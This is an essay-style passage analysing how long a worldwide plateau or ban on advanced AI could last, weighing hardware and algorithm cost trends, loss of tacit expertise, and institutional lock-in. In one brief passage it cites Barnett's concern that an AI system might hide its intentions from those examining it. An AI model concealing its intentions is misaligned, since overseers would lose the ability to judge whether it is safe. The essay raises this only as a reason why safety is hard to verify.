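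A barrier that multiplies costs by about a million would last 300 years only if prices halved no more than once every 15 years. If prices kept halving every two and a half years, a barrier would have to multiply costs by about 10³⁶ to last that long, which no tax or treaty could do.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose the first halving takes two and a half years and each later one takes 10% longer than the last. A millionfold barrier then lasts about 140 years. If each takes 16% longer, the barrier lasts nearly 290 years, and the final halving alone takes 42 years. A modest but persistent slowdown can therefore turn a delay of decades into one of centuries, and chip-making has physical limits that could cause such a slowdown.

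Barnett's inputs come from past data, and chips have recently improved faster. Epoch AI earlier estimated that graphics processors' performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. For AI chips sold from 2023 to the end of 2025, it finds that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

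The improvement was uneven, at only about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Rents can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip had risen 40%. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described the market reversing. At the current trend, a 40% increase cancels about ten months of progress, so swings like these matter little over a century.

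According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest AI systems has risen about fivefold a year, which would mean a 3,000-fold increase by 2030. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, and most of the rest presumably comes from bigger budgets and longer training. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would take about 20 years to deliver the same increase. On these figures, a loss of interest among investors would delay a given amount of computing by decades rather than centuries.

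Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision this amount halved about every 9 months. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) arrives at the same pace for recent AI by pooling four estimates. The one with the most weight tracks how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other three concern training. The range is from a factor of 1.5 a year to a factor of 7.5, and the underlying sources differ tenfold.

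Some estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others (2025) of about sixfold a year. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues find that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. But this is the price of running a model. Ending a plateau would require training a better one, and training costs might fall more slowly.

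| What gets cheaper | Halving time | Elevenfold barrier lasts | Millionfold barrier lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, older trend | 2.5 years | 9 years | 50 years |
| Chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 6 years | 34 years |
| Algorithms, pooled estimate | 9 months | 3 years | 15 years |
| Chips and algorithms together | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| Pace needed for a 300-year barrier | 15 years | 52 years | 300 years |

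Progress in algorithms might not continue through a plateau as easily as Barnett supposes. He thinks that small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas that researchers post online, mostly sustains it, and that stopping it would take a worldwide police force. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt the first claim. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from a small model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated the total gain for small models, including improvements they had not tested, at less than a hundredfold.

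Most of the missing gain appeared only at large scale. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, the team estimated that 88% of the progress they could account for (measured in multiplicative terms) came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

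So a ban that allowed small experiments but prevented large ones would also hold back much of the progress in algorithms. A hundredfold gain over eleven years means that the compute needed halves every 20 months, and progress for small models is slower than that. At the 20-month rate, better algorithms alone would take 33 years to undo a millionfold barrier, about as long as better chips alone, and the two together would take 17 years.

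Even this is much less than three centuries, so a barrier of fixed size seems unlikely to sustain a long plateau. But the recent rates all come from a boom. In Tadepalli's figures, the staff of leading AI laboratories more than doubles each year, and nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve with a constant number of researchers, especially if new ideas get harder to find. The table shows how long a barrier would last if the world kept investing as it does now, which a world on a plateau probably wouldn't do.

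### An assumption about history

Bostrom, Leicht and Barnett all assume that research or its by-products will continue. Fisher and Severini object that nobody can establish this by technical means. In their view, people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how history works, even when they argue about chips and algorithms. An expert in machine learning has no special knowledge of whether the next three centuries will resemble the last one.

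Many people have made confident forecasts by extrapolating from past progress. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that human thought would follow "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that every individual technology levels off, but holds that each gives way to a steeper successor, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, reads the same record as the middle of an S-curve that will flatten. But Modis has misjudged where a curve would flatten. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at about 72% of the population, and in the United States it has since passed 90%. The data up to a given year fit both interpretations, so people must choose between them on other grounds.

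Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers, who call the transformation inevitable, from "weak" ones, who call it likely. They count Bostrom among the weak, because he says only that two conditions will probably hold: technological development continues, and superintelligence is feasible. But they suspect that the strong view still influenced the dates he gives in *Superintelligence*, which he took from surveys of experts. Fewer than a third of those approached for the more recent survey replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend such conferences may well already believe the transformation is inevitable, in which case the survey's dates only reflect that belief.

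This is a fair criticism of the dates, but the claim that a plateau will probably end within a few centuries doesn't depend on them or on exponential growth. If a plateau has a constant 0.5% chance of ending each year, it has a 78% chance of ending within 300 years. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes human-level AI is on the horizon must assume continued exponential progress, but slow and irregular progress might be enough for a transition within the next three centuries.

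The weaker claim does need progress to persist, and the objection is stronger against that assumption. Bostrom observes that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice, and that whole regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. He regards these as exceptions to a clear overall direction. But fast progress has lasted only two or three centuries, which is a small sample from which to predict the next three.

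Someone who claims only a high probability can accept this doubt and quantify it. If each of Bostrom's two conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and the two are independent, there is an 81% chance that both hold. A transition is then likely, but there is still a 19% chance that at least one condition fails. This position is sensible, but it is weaker than the claim that progress ends *any* plateau. The 90% estimates are also judgments about history, as Fisher and Severini would point out.

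They also think that belief in inevitability helps bring AI about, since states and companies that expect someone to build it will race to be first. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. That belief might keep research going for some time, but it could fade after a century of disappointment, and the conjecture requires that someone keep trying.

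## The view that lost expertise could make a plateau permanent

After a long enough pause in AI development, people might be unable to resume it because everyone with the necessary tacit knowledge had died. In *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on the sociology of technology, MacKenzie gives riding a bicycle as an everyday example of such knowledge. Most people can do it but cannot explain how, so they teach children by showing them and letting them make mistakes. Because there are no complete instructions for such a skill, MacKenzie sees no reason why recovering it once lost should be easier than acquiring it was the first time.

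An industry could lose knowledge of this kind in stages. When production stops, firms no longer take on beginners. Experienced staff move to other work, get out of practice and eventually retire. If their ages range evenly from 25 to 65, half will have reached 65 after twenty years, and all after forty. Suppliers with no other customers close, and their staff also move to other work. A restart after ten years might need little more than money and some former staff. After thirty years it would also need new suppliers, and after sixty people would have to work out how to do the work without help from anyone who had done it before.

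### The narrow base of chipmaking

Advanced chipmaking looks especially vulnerable because so few organisations can do each part of it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML depends on two German firms, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. One of those lasers has 457,329 parts, according to the historian Chris Miller's 2022 book *Chip War*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. If ASML or Zeiss closed for good, no other company could replace it quickly.

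China has been trying to build such a machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, and a country that tried the same thing three centuries into a plateau would have no such engineers to hire.

Some chipmaking would continue without these firms, though, because many companies in many countries make older kinds of chips. If falling back on those chips raised the price of computing a hundredfold, and the price then went back to halving every two and a half years, it would return to its earlier level in about 17 years. The delay would be much longer only if the loss also reached the older factories or kept prices from falling.

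### How a skill can fade while people still practise it

A skill might also decay while people still practice it, if there are too few of them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) modeled this process to explain Tasmania's archaeological record. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made some of the missing items. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. They found no bone tools from about 3,500 years ago onward.

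In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them fall short. The typical shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the results vary. A few learners, through luck or a useful mistake, end up better than the person they copied. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The second term is the expected gap between the best of N learners and a typical one. It grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptional. The first term is what the next generation loses in copying that person. Skill falls when the loss is greater than the gap, which happens when N is below exp(α/β − 0.577).

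If a skill's difficulty, α/β, is 7, a learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the person they copy, and the group needs about 600 learners to maintain the skill. If α/β is 10, the chance is about one in 22,000 and the group needs about 12,400. Each one-point increase in difficulty multiplies the required number by 2.7. Henrich starts from an estimated population of 4,000 Tasmanians, excludes children and older people, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and arrives at about 800 learners. A group of that size could maintain the easier skill but would gradually lose the harder one. In the model, some skills can also improve while others disappear, and Tasmanian stone tools seem to have become somewhat finer during the same period.

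The decline can be slow. Halving the number of learners lowers the change in skill per generation by 0.69β, whether the number falls from 12,000 to 6,000 or from 1,000 to 500. But Tasmanians went without bone tools for about 3,500 years, with no contact with the people across the strait who still made them. In a worldwide plateau, everyone would be similarly unable to relearn a lost skill from others, because no other population would still have it.

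A large industry could also fall below the threshold if it divided its work finely enough. ASML employs more than 40,000 people. If they split evenly into 200 specialities, each would have about 200 learners, too few by this formula to maintain even the easier skill.

### What the critics dispute

The strongest objection to the Tasmanian case is that the lost tools were easy to make. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder. If the group had become too small to maintain difficult skills, it should have lost the skills for these first.

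The critics also object to how people learn in the model. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, discusses a suggestion that the result depends on two strong assumptions, one about how skill varies within a group and the other that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. Vaesen and colleagues report that the link between population size and skill disappears if everyone copies only a parent, or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. They add that a group with fewer gifted learners could compensate by practising more. Henrich's side defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, but Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if complexity means that the parts of a technique depend on one another.

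Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already considered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The effect disappears only if everyone always copies a parent. They cite evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is visibly better, such as a great hunter. They leave the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper and maintain that little in the theory depends on it.

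Data from other societies are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found the predicted link. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues did find that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, although Collard is one of the critics. Henrich and colleagues answer that a census is the wrong measure, because the number of people who share information may be much larger than one village or language group.

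Experimental results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier examples. The planes flew further over time only when each person saw one example, and people who worked alone by trial and error improved about as much. Those who saw more examples may have had too much to remember.

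Nobody has measured α or β for chip engineers' work, so the thresholds of 600 and 12,400 can't safely be applied to them. The model also leaves out help that modern experts have. MacKenzie reports one insider's count of about fifty good nuclear weapons designers in the United States in the late 1980s. By the formula, fifty learners can maintain a skill only if α/β is below about 4.5. But American weapons did not get steadily worse, presumably because the designers also had records, computers and test explosions that revealed their mistakes. The Tasmanian model is therefore weaker evidence that a small industry will lose a skill than that a small group can.

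### Could people forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since they depend on both published physics and a large, specialised industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that, contrary to the common view, these weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to redo much of the original inventing. They suggest that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

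Their first evidence comes from the original American bomb project. By 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb well, and some thought the rest would be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had estimated that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the difficulty lay in practical tasks, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

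MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgment to decide when to trust the programs. Designers said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found that he couldn't. Production depended on similar skills. For one bonding process, no instrument could match the human eye at spotting the slightly hazy look of a properly cleaned metal surface.

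Many of the interviewees had a motive to say this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the argument made tests seem indispensable. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to promote their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough on their own.

The third kind of evidence is how long other countries took. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

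| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |
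| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

No later country built an atomic bomb faster than the United States did. The Soviet team had a description of the American bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it, but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The British team included Fuchs himself and others who had worked at Los Alamos, yet they knew little about working plutonium, and none of them could make the crucibles needed for it. They never managed to cast the explosive parts to exactly the right shape, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

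These times reflect more than the loss of skill. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and people than designing the weapon. Some also had fewer resources than the United States or were in less of a hurry. All of them succeeded in ten years or less, so even if a lack of tacit knowledge caused the whole delay, it added no more than ten years.

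Buying equipment did not remove Iraq's need for skilled people. Iraq began a nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, when computers and precision tools were much easier to get than they had been in 1945. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, searched the scientific literature thoroughly and obtained relevant computer programs. By 1991 it still had no practical design, according to one assessment because it lacked skilled people. The programme might have gone faster if an Israeli air raid had not destroyed its route to plutonium in 1981.

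### Why it helps to know that a thing works

MacKenzie and Spinardi stop well short of saying that nuclear weapons could disappear for good, partly because people would still know that the bomb had worked. Before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense, and it began an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country smaller than a superpower could build one. Later builders also knew which routes worked. The United States had developed two explosive materials and two designs at once in case some failed, but the Soviet Union could begin with plutonium alone.

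Related industries can also preserve some of the skill. Nuclear power stations train people to handle plutonium and predict how neutrons behave, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape an explosion. Similarly, a society that gave up AI might keep making chips for telephones and writing software for banks. Its engineers would have lost some of the craft of training large models, but they would still have related skills to build on.

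If people lost today's AI, they would still know that machines had once written programs and proved theorems, and roughly how much computing that had taken. This would encourage them to rebuild it. But on a plateau nobody would ever have built *transformative* AI, so recovering the old skills would only return people to the plateau, and they still wouldn't know that transformative AI was possible.

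### A lost material and its recovery

The United States has already lost and recovered the ability to make one nuclear weapons material. In the 1980s, American plants made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, it had trouble producing it. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency spent $69 million on the problem and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008.

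The auditors' explanation closely fits the theory. Domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009) reported that they concluded the agency had kept few records of the process, and the old plant had been torn down in the 1990s. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency says it never lost the recipe and had the usual trouble starting up a complicated production line, made worse because many experienced staff had retired. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a recipe is of limited use if nobody can make it work.

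Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later reported that the original raw material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have solved the problem. Their successors found the cause by experiment.

This case is encouraging, but it was an easy one because the gap lasted less than twenty years, some of the original staff were still alive, and the agency had a large budget and a strong reason to succeed. Advanced chipmaking involves many materials and processes that might pose similar problems. If restarting it meant solving a hundred problems of this size, at $69 million each, the total cost would be $6.9 billion, which a rich country could easily afford. But solving them one after another, at a year each, would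 take a century, so the delay would depend a good deal on how many of the problems people could work on at once.

### When people stop learning because AI does the work

In the newer form of the argument, expertise could be lost even without a halt in production, because people might use AI so much that they stop acquiring the skills it replaces. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, looked for this effect among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

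A drop of a fifth within months is striking because the doctors were experienced. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and something else that changed at the same time, such as workload, might explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI. A lapse of attention in people who already have a skill is much less likely to make a plateau permanent than a generation never learning the skill.

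*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Peterson, models a society where people can learn either from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that mostly repeats common views. When learning from the AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it has no price advantage. People in the model can resist this if they notice that unusual knowledge has become valuable and look for it.

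Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 working paper, describe a mechanism closer to the loss of tacit skill. When people work something out for themselves, they solve their own problem and add a little to what everyone knows. Good AI advice removes the reason to make the effort. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort in response, this shared knowledge can eventually shrink to nothing, even though everybody still gets good advice. The result comes from a model of a simplified economy, and nobody has observed such a collapse.

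Nuclear weapons laboratories faced this problem on a small scale when testing paused in 1958. Without explosions to check their calculations, designers relied more on computer programs. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When tests resumed three years later, one showed that the programs had badly underestimated how much weapons deteriorate with age. The designers had grown more confident without knowing any more, and only a test revealed this.

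However, a society that relied on AI in this way would still have AI that could design chips and train new models, even if its people understood little. Lost expertise would prolong the plateau only if progress needed an insight that the AI couldn't produce, or if the AI stopped working and nobody could repair it.

### What a stored model could teach

Much of the knowledge behind AI is stored in programs, papers and trained models, which are easy to copy. That makes it easier to preserve than the knowledge of how to make bone tools or bombs. A downloaded model can also answer questions, which a manual can't. An apprentice chipmaker could describe a failed batch, or show the model a photograph of it, and ask what to try next.

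A model learns mostly from what people have recorded, though, so it may lack the same tacit knowledge that the manuals lack. It could not have known about the impurity in Fogbank, because nobody did, but it could have suggested likely causes and ways to test for them, and people would have needed fewer failed attempts. Iraq's engineers had a library and some programs, but no expert to consult at every step. A stored model could partly fill that role. It is hard to say how well, since nobody has yet used a model to revive an industry after its last practitioner had died.

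People using it to relearn how to make computers would also need a working computer to run it on, but running a model takes far less computation than training one. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, needs roughly 200 billion calculations for each word or so of its answer. A machine doing a billion calculations a second, about the speed of a desktop computer in 2000, would need more than three minutes per word, even if it could read the stored numbers fast enough. A hundred-word answer would take about five and a half hours. Learning from it would be frustratingly slow but possible. People could build such a machine without ASML, but they would still have to keep or regain the chipmaking of a generation ago.

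Storing the models is less of an obstacle, as long as somebody maintains the archives. Disks and memory chips deteriorate, so an archive might need a fresh copy every ten years, or thirty copies in three centuries. If each copy has a 99% chance of succeeding, a single archive has a 74% chance of lasting that long. With ten archives that fail independently, the chance of losing them all is less than one in 500,000. But the failures might well be connected, because a government could order every archive to delete its models, or the software that reads the files could fall out of use everywhere at once.

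People must also want to learn. Henrich mentions that Tasmanians watched Europeans catch large numbers of fish, some 3,800 years after fish bones disappeared from the island's archaeological record. The Europeans were willing to teach them, but the idea of eating fish disgusted the Tasmanians, and they repeatedly refused it. Archaeologists disagree about whether the Tasmanians' ancestors had ever fished, since the old bones might have come from the stomachs of seals. Either way, watching the Europeans succeed did not make the Tasmanians want to copy them. A society that regarded AI as useless or repellent might similarly leave a good archive unread.

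### How far the loss of skill can lower the exit rate

Lost expertise can make a restart only so much harder, because little is left to lose once the last expert has died and the last supplier has closed. In the worst case, people have to invent the technology again. Getting from the first transistor in 1947 to the chips of 2026 took 79 years. A later society with similar resources and effort might need about a lifetime to repeat this, and probably less, since it would know which inventions had succeeded. With fewer people or smaller budgets, it could take centuries.

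Loss of expertise lowers a plateau's yearly chance of ending for a while and then stops lowering it. Suppose that chance starts at 1%, falls steadily to 0.2% over fifty years as expertise is lost, and then stays there. The chance of the plateau lasting 300 years rises from 5% to about 45%. But the chance of it lasting 3,000 years is only about 0.2%, and it cannot be permanent if the yearly chance of ending stays at 0.2%.

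Lost expertise could therefore help a plateau last for centuries, but on its own it would only delay the exit. For the plateau to be permanent, something would have to keep reducing the chance that anyone tries to recover the skill and succeeds. MacKenzie and Spinardi come to a similar view of nuclear weapons. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a rearming country down and gives others time to notice, but they think a lasting end to the weapons would also require control of the materials and a change in what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further and argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible would require dismantling the whole system that supports the weapons, including its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons, and setting up new forms of government oversight.

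## The view that institutions could hold a plateau in place

Losing expertise lowers the exit rate only until the expertise is gone, but a ban might keep lowering it, because each generation can renew the law and people may become more reluctant to lift it as it ages. Anyone who expects a plateau to last many centuries therefore has good reason to look to institutions to sustain it. Those institutions would have to achieve *lock-in*, meaning that they keep themselves and their policies in place despite later pressure for change.

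### Three routes to an indefinite ban

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett suggests three ways a society could end up with an indefinite ban. Governments could write one into law because they feared AI in general, much as people now fear human cloning. They could declare a temporary halt and keep extending it, as when Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became a plan to close every plant. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone could build a new system, which Barnett compares to American rules on nuclear reactors.

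Some of these bans would be easier to undo than others. A temporary halt lapses unless its supporters win every renewal. If it comes up for renewal every five years and they win 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. If they win 99% of the time, the chances are 82% and 55%. A permanent law stays in force until opponents have the votes to repeal it. Strict regulation may be the hardest to reverse, because it can consist of hundreds of separate rules and opponents would have to repeal most of them.

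In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI ban at between 10% and 50%. He counted a ban as indefinite if it had no fixed expiry date and delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. A ban that collapsed after fifteen years could qualify, so the estimate is mostly about whether a long halt will begin. Barnett was much more doubtful that one could last. He thought that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a country that broke the ban could become enormously rich.

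### Why a temporary halt might not end

Barnett thinks governments would extend a temporary halt by default, because he sees no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He doubts that developers could supply proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, if the law demanded it. Ordinarily, someone who wants to stop a product has to show that it is dangerous, but under this kind of ban AI would stay off the market until someone proved it safe.

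A ban could also help preserve that ignorance. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban that workers bring about to protect their jobs. They warn that it might stall research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because the public might see such research as a step towards the machines it fears. If a society required proof of safety before lifting the ban but forbade the research that could provide it, that condition would never be met. Sterri and Skjelbred also describe a better outcome, in which labour movements distinguish alignment from other AI research and allow it to continue until the ban can safely end. Even then, researchers would have to establish the safety of systems they were not allowed to build.

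Barnett expects the fear of a sudden jump to grow with the overhang, and this fear could also delay the end of a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people would have had no chance to test the new systems gradually in ordinary use. Companies might also replace many workers at once.

Meanwhile, the people with a stake in the ban might come to outnumber those with a stake in ending it. Barnett expects some people to support the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting their jobs or keeping society as it is. Companies that sold the permitted kinds of AI might also support it, since it would protect them from better products. On the other side, no firms would already be making money from more advanced AI, and fewer and fewer engineers would know how to build it.

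This is a good reason to expect a halt to outlast its original deadline, but a weaker reason to expect it to last for centuries. The overhang may not grow much if the chip industry slows down too, and someone may eventually find a way to verify that a system is safe. These pressures also work only on governments that accept the ban, since a country that never demanded proof of safety has no reason to wait for it.

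### A ban that nobody gains by breaking

A ban can last for thousands of years, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne require, only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by breaking it. The signers' good intentions are not enough, because the officials who must uphold the ban in 2500 may not share them.

A simple calculation shows how such an equilibrium could fail without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a state gains G if it secretly builds forbidden AI and succeeds, and loses L if others catch it first. If they catch it with probability p, cheating does not pay as long as

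pL ≥ (1 − p)G

When the chance of catching a cheater is 90%, a penalty one-ninth as large as the prize is enough to deter cheating. At 50%, the penalty has to equal the prize, and at 10%, it has to be nine times as large. If the prize is comparable to an industrial revolution, there may be no penalty that large. A ban could therefore be stable while forbidden projects need huge, conspicuous data centres, but become unstable once they fit in an ordinary building.

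The three philosophers consider bans of increasing severity. The mildest would allow current systems and forbid more powerful ones. A harsher ban would outlaw all machine learning, and the harshest would outlaw artificial computation, for example by prohibiting programming languages. They worry that the mildest ban would draw a fuzzy line. A fuzzy line can move a long way over centuries. If regulators raised the permitted size of an AI system by 5% a year, the limit would grow about 130-fold in a century and more than two-million-fold in three, although no single increase would look like the end of the ban. The harsher bans would draw clearer lines, but they would deprive people of far more, so more people would want to end them.

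They see three obstacles to any such ban. First, there is no global agreement that AI threatens the world's survival. They quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2024, "We don't have clear and present danger." Second, governments and laboratories are strongly tempted to continue because advanced AI has many profitable uses and engineers enjoy building it. This temptation may increase as people come to depend on AI in their work and private lives. Third, AI development is a race in which each competitor could win vast rewards while everyone shares the risk, and one competitor's quitting would not stop the others.

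A ban that overcame these obstacles might have to overcome the first one again. If the ban worked, it would prevent disasters caused by advanced AI, and people born two centuries later, having seen none, might reasonably wonder whether there had ever been much to fear.

### How the world might come to agree

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe three paths to a ban. The first is careful public reflection, for which they suggest the ending of chattel slavery as a precedent. In the second, world leaders decide that developing extremely powerful AI would be immoral. In the third, leaders ban it out of self-interest, because it could threaten their position at the top. Self-interest may be the more durable motive, since future leaders would also want to protect their power. But it could quickly stop supporting a ban if a new leader thought that AI would strengthen their position.

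On another path, AI systems persuade humanity to stop advancing AI. The paper cites an argument by Salib that AI systems will not want to improve themselves. This path is hard to reconcile with a plateau, because an AI that could persuade every major government to adopt a permanent ban would already have changed the course of history.

The path the paper discusses at greatest length is an accident. It could convince people that AI is dangerous and give governments something specific to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it. A tiny accident probably wouldn't lead to a ban, and a huge one is less likely to happen and might leave nobody to impose one. AI would have to be clearly to blame, with no easy fix that would let people carry on. A near miss or a faked accident might be enough. The paper acknowledges, however, that no accident has curbed a technology for a thousand years.

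Sterri and Skjelbred place more hope in anger over lost jobs, which nobody can dismiss as a technical glitch. They argue that unions could coordinate across borders, and that small businesses and other employers might join them. Automation would have to be fast to provoke this response. If it were slow, workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments could calm them with small concessions.

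In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest would produce a global equilibrium, because discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. Besides, the rapid automation that angered workers would also make the economy more dependent on AI. One point in favour of Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal is that workers in every generation would have jobs to protect, so the motive would not fade as the memory of an accident does.

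### What the probabilities imply

Later in *AI Survival Stories*, the three philosophers calculate the risk from AI for several imagined forecasters. Each forecaster gives a probability that scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and a probability that a ban stops it if those barriers don't. The table combines these to give the overall chance that humanity ends up relying on a ban. The last column shows the highest constant exit rate that would justify the forecaster's confidence in a ban, assuming the ban began immediately and had to last 3,000 years.

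| Forecaster | Science stops AI | A ban stops AI, if science does not | Humanity relies on a ban | Exit rate needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 9% | 1 in 1,300 |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 18% | 1 in 1,900 |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 29% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 in 4,300 |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 9% | 1 in 28,500 |

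Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the strong optimist unreasonable and offer the other figures as illustrations. Even the pessimist's 10% requires a remarkably stable ban. The requirement is stricter if a ban might never begin. If the chance of one starting is only 50%, the top of Barnett's range, someone who gives a ban a 30% chance of success overall must believe it has a 60% chance of lasting 3,000 years once it starts. That requires an annual exit rate of about 1 in 5,900.

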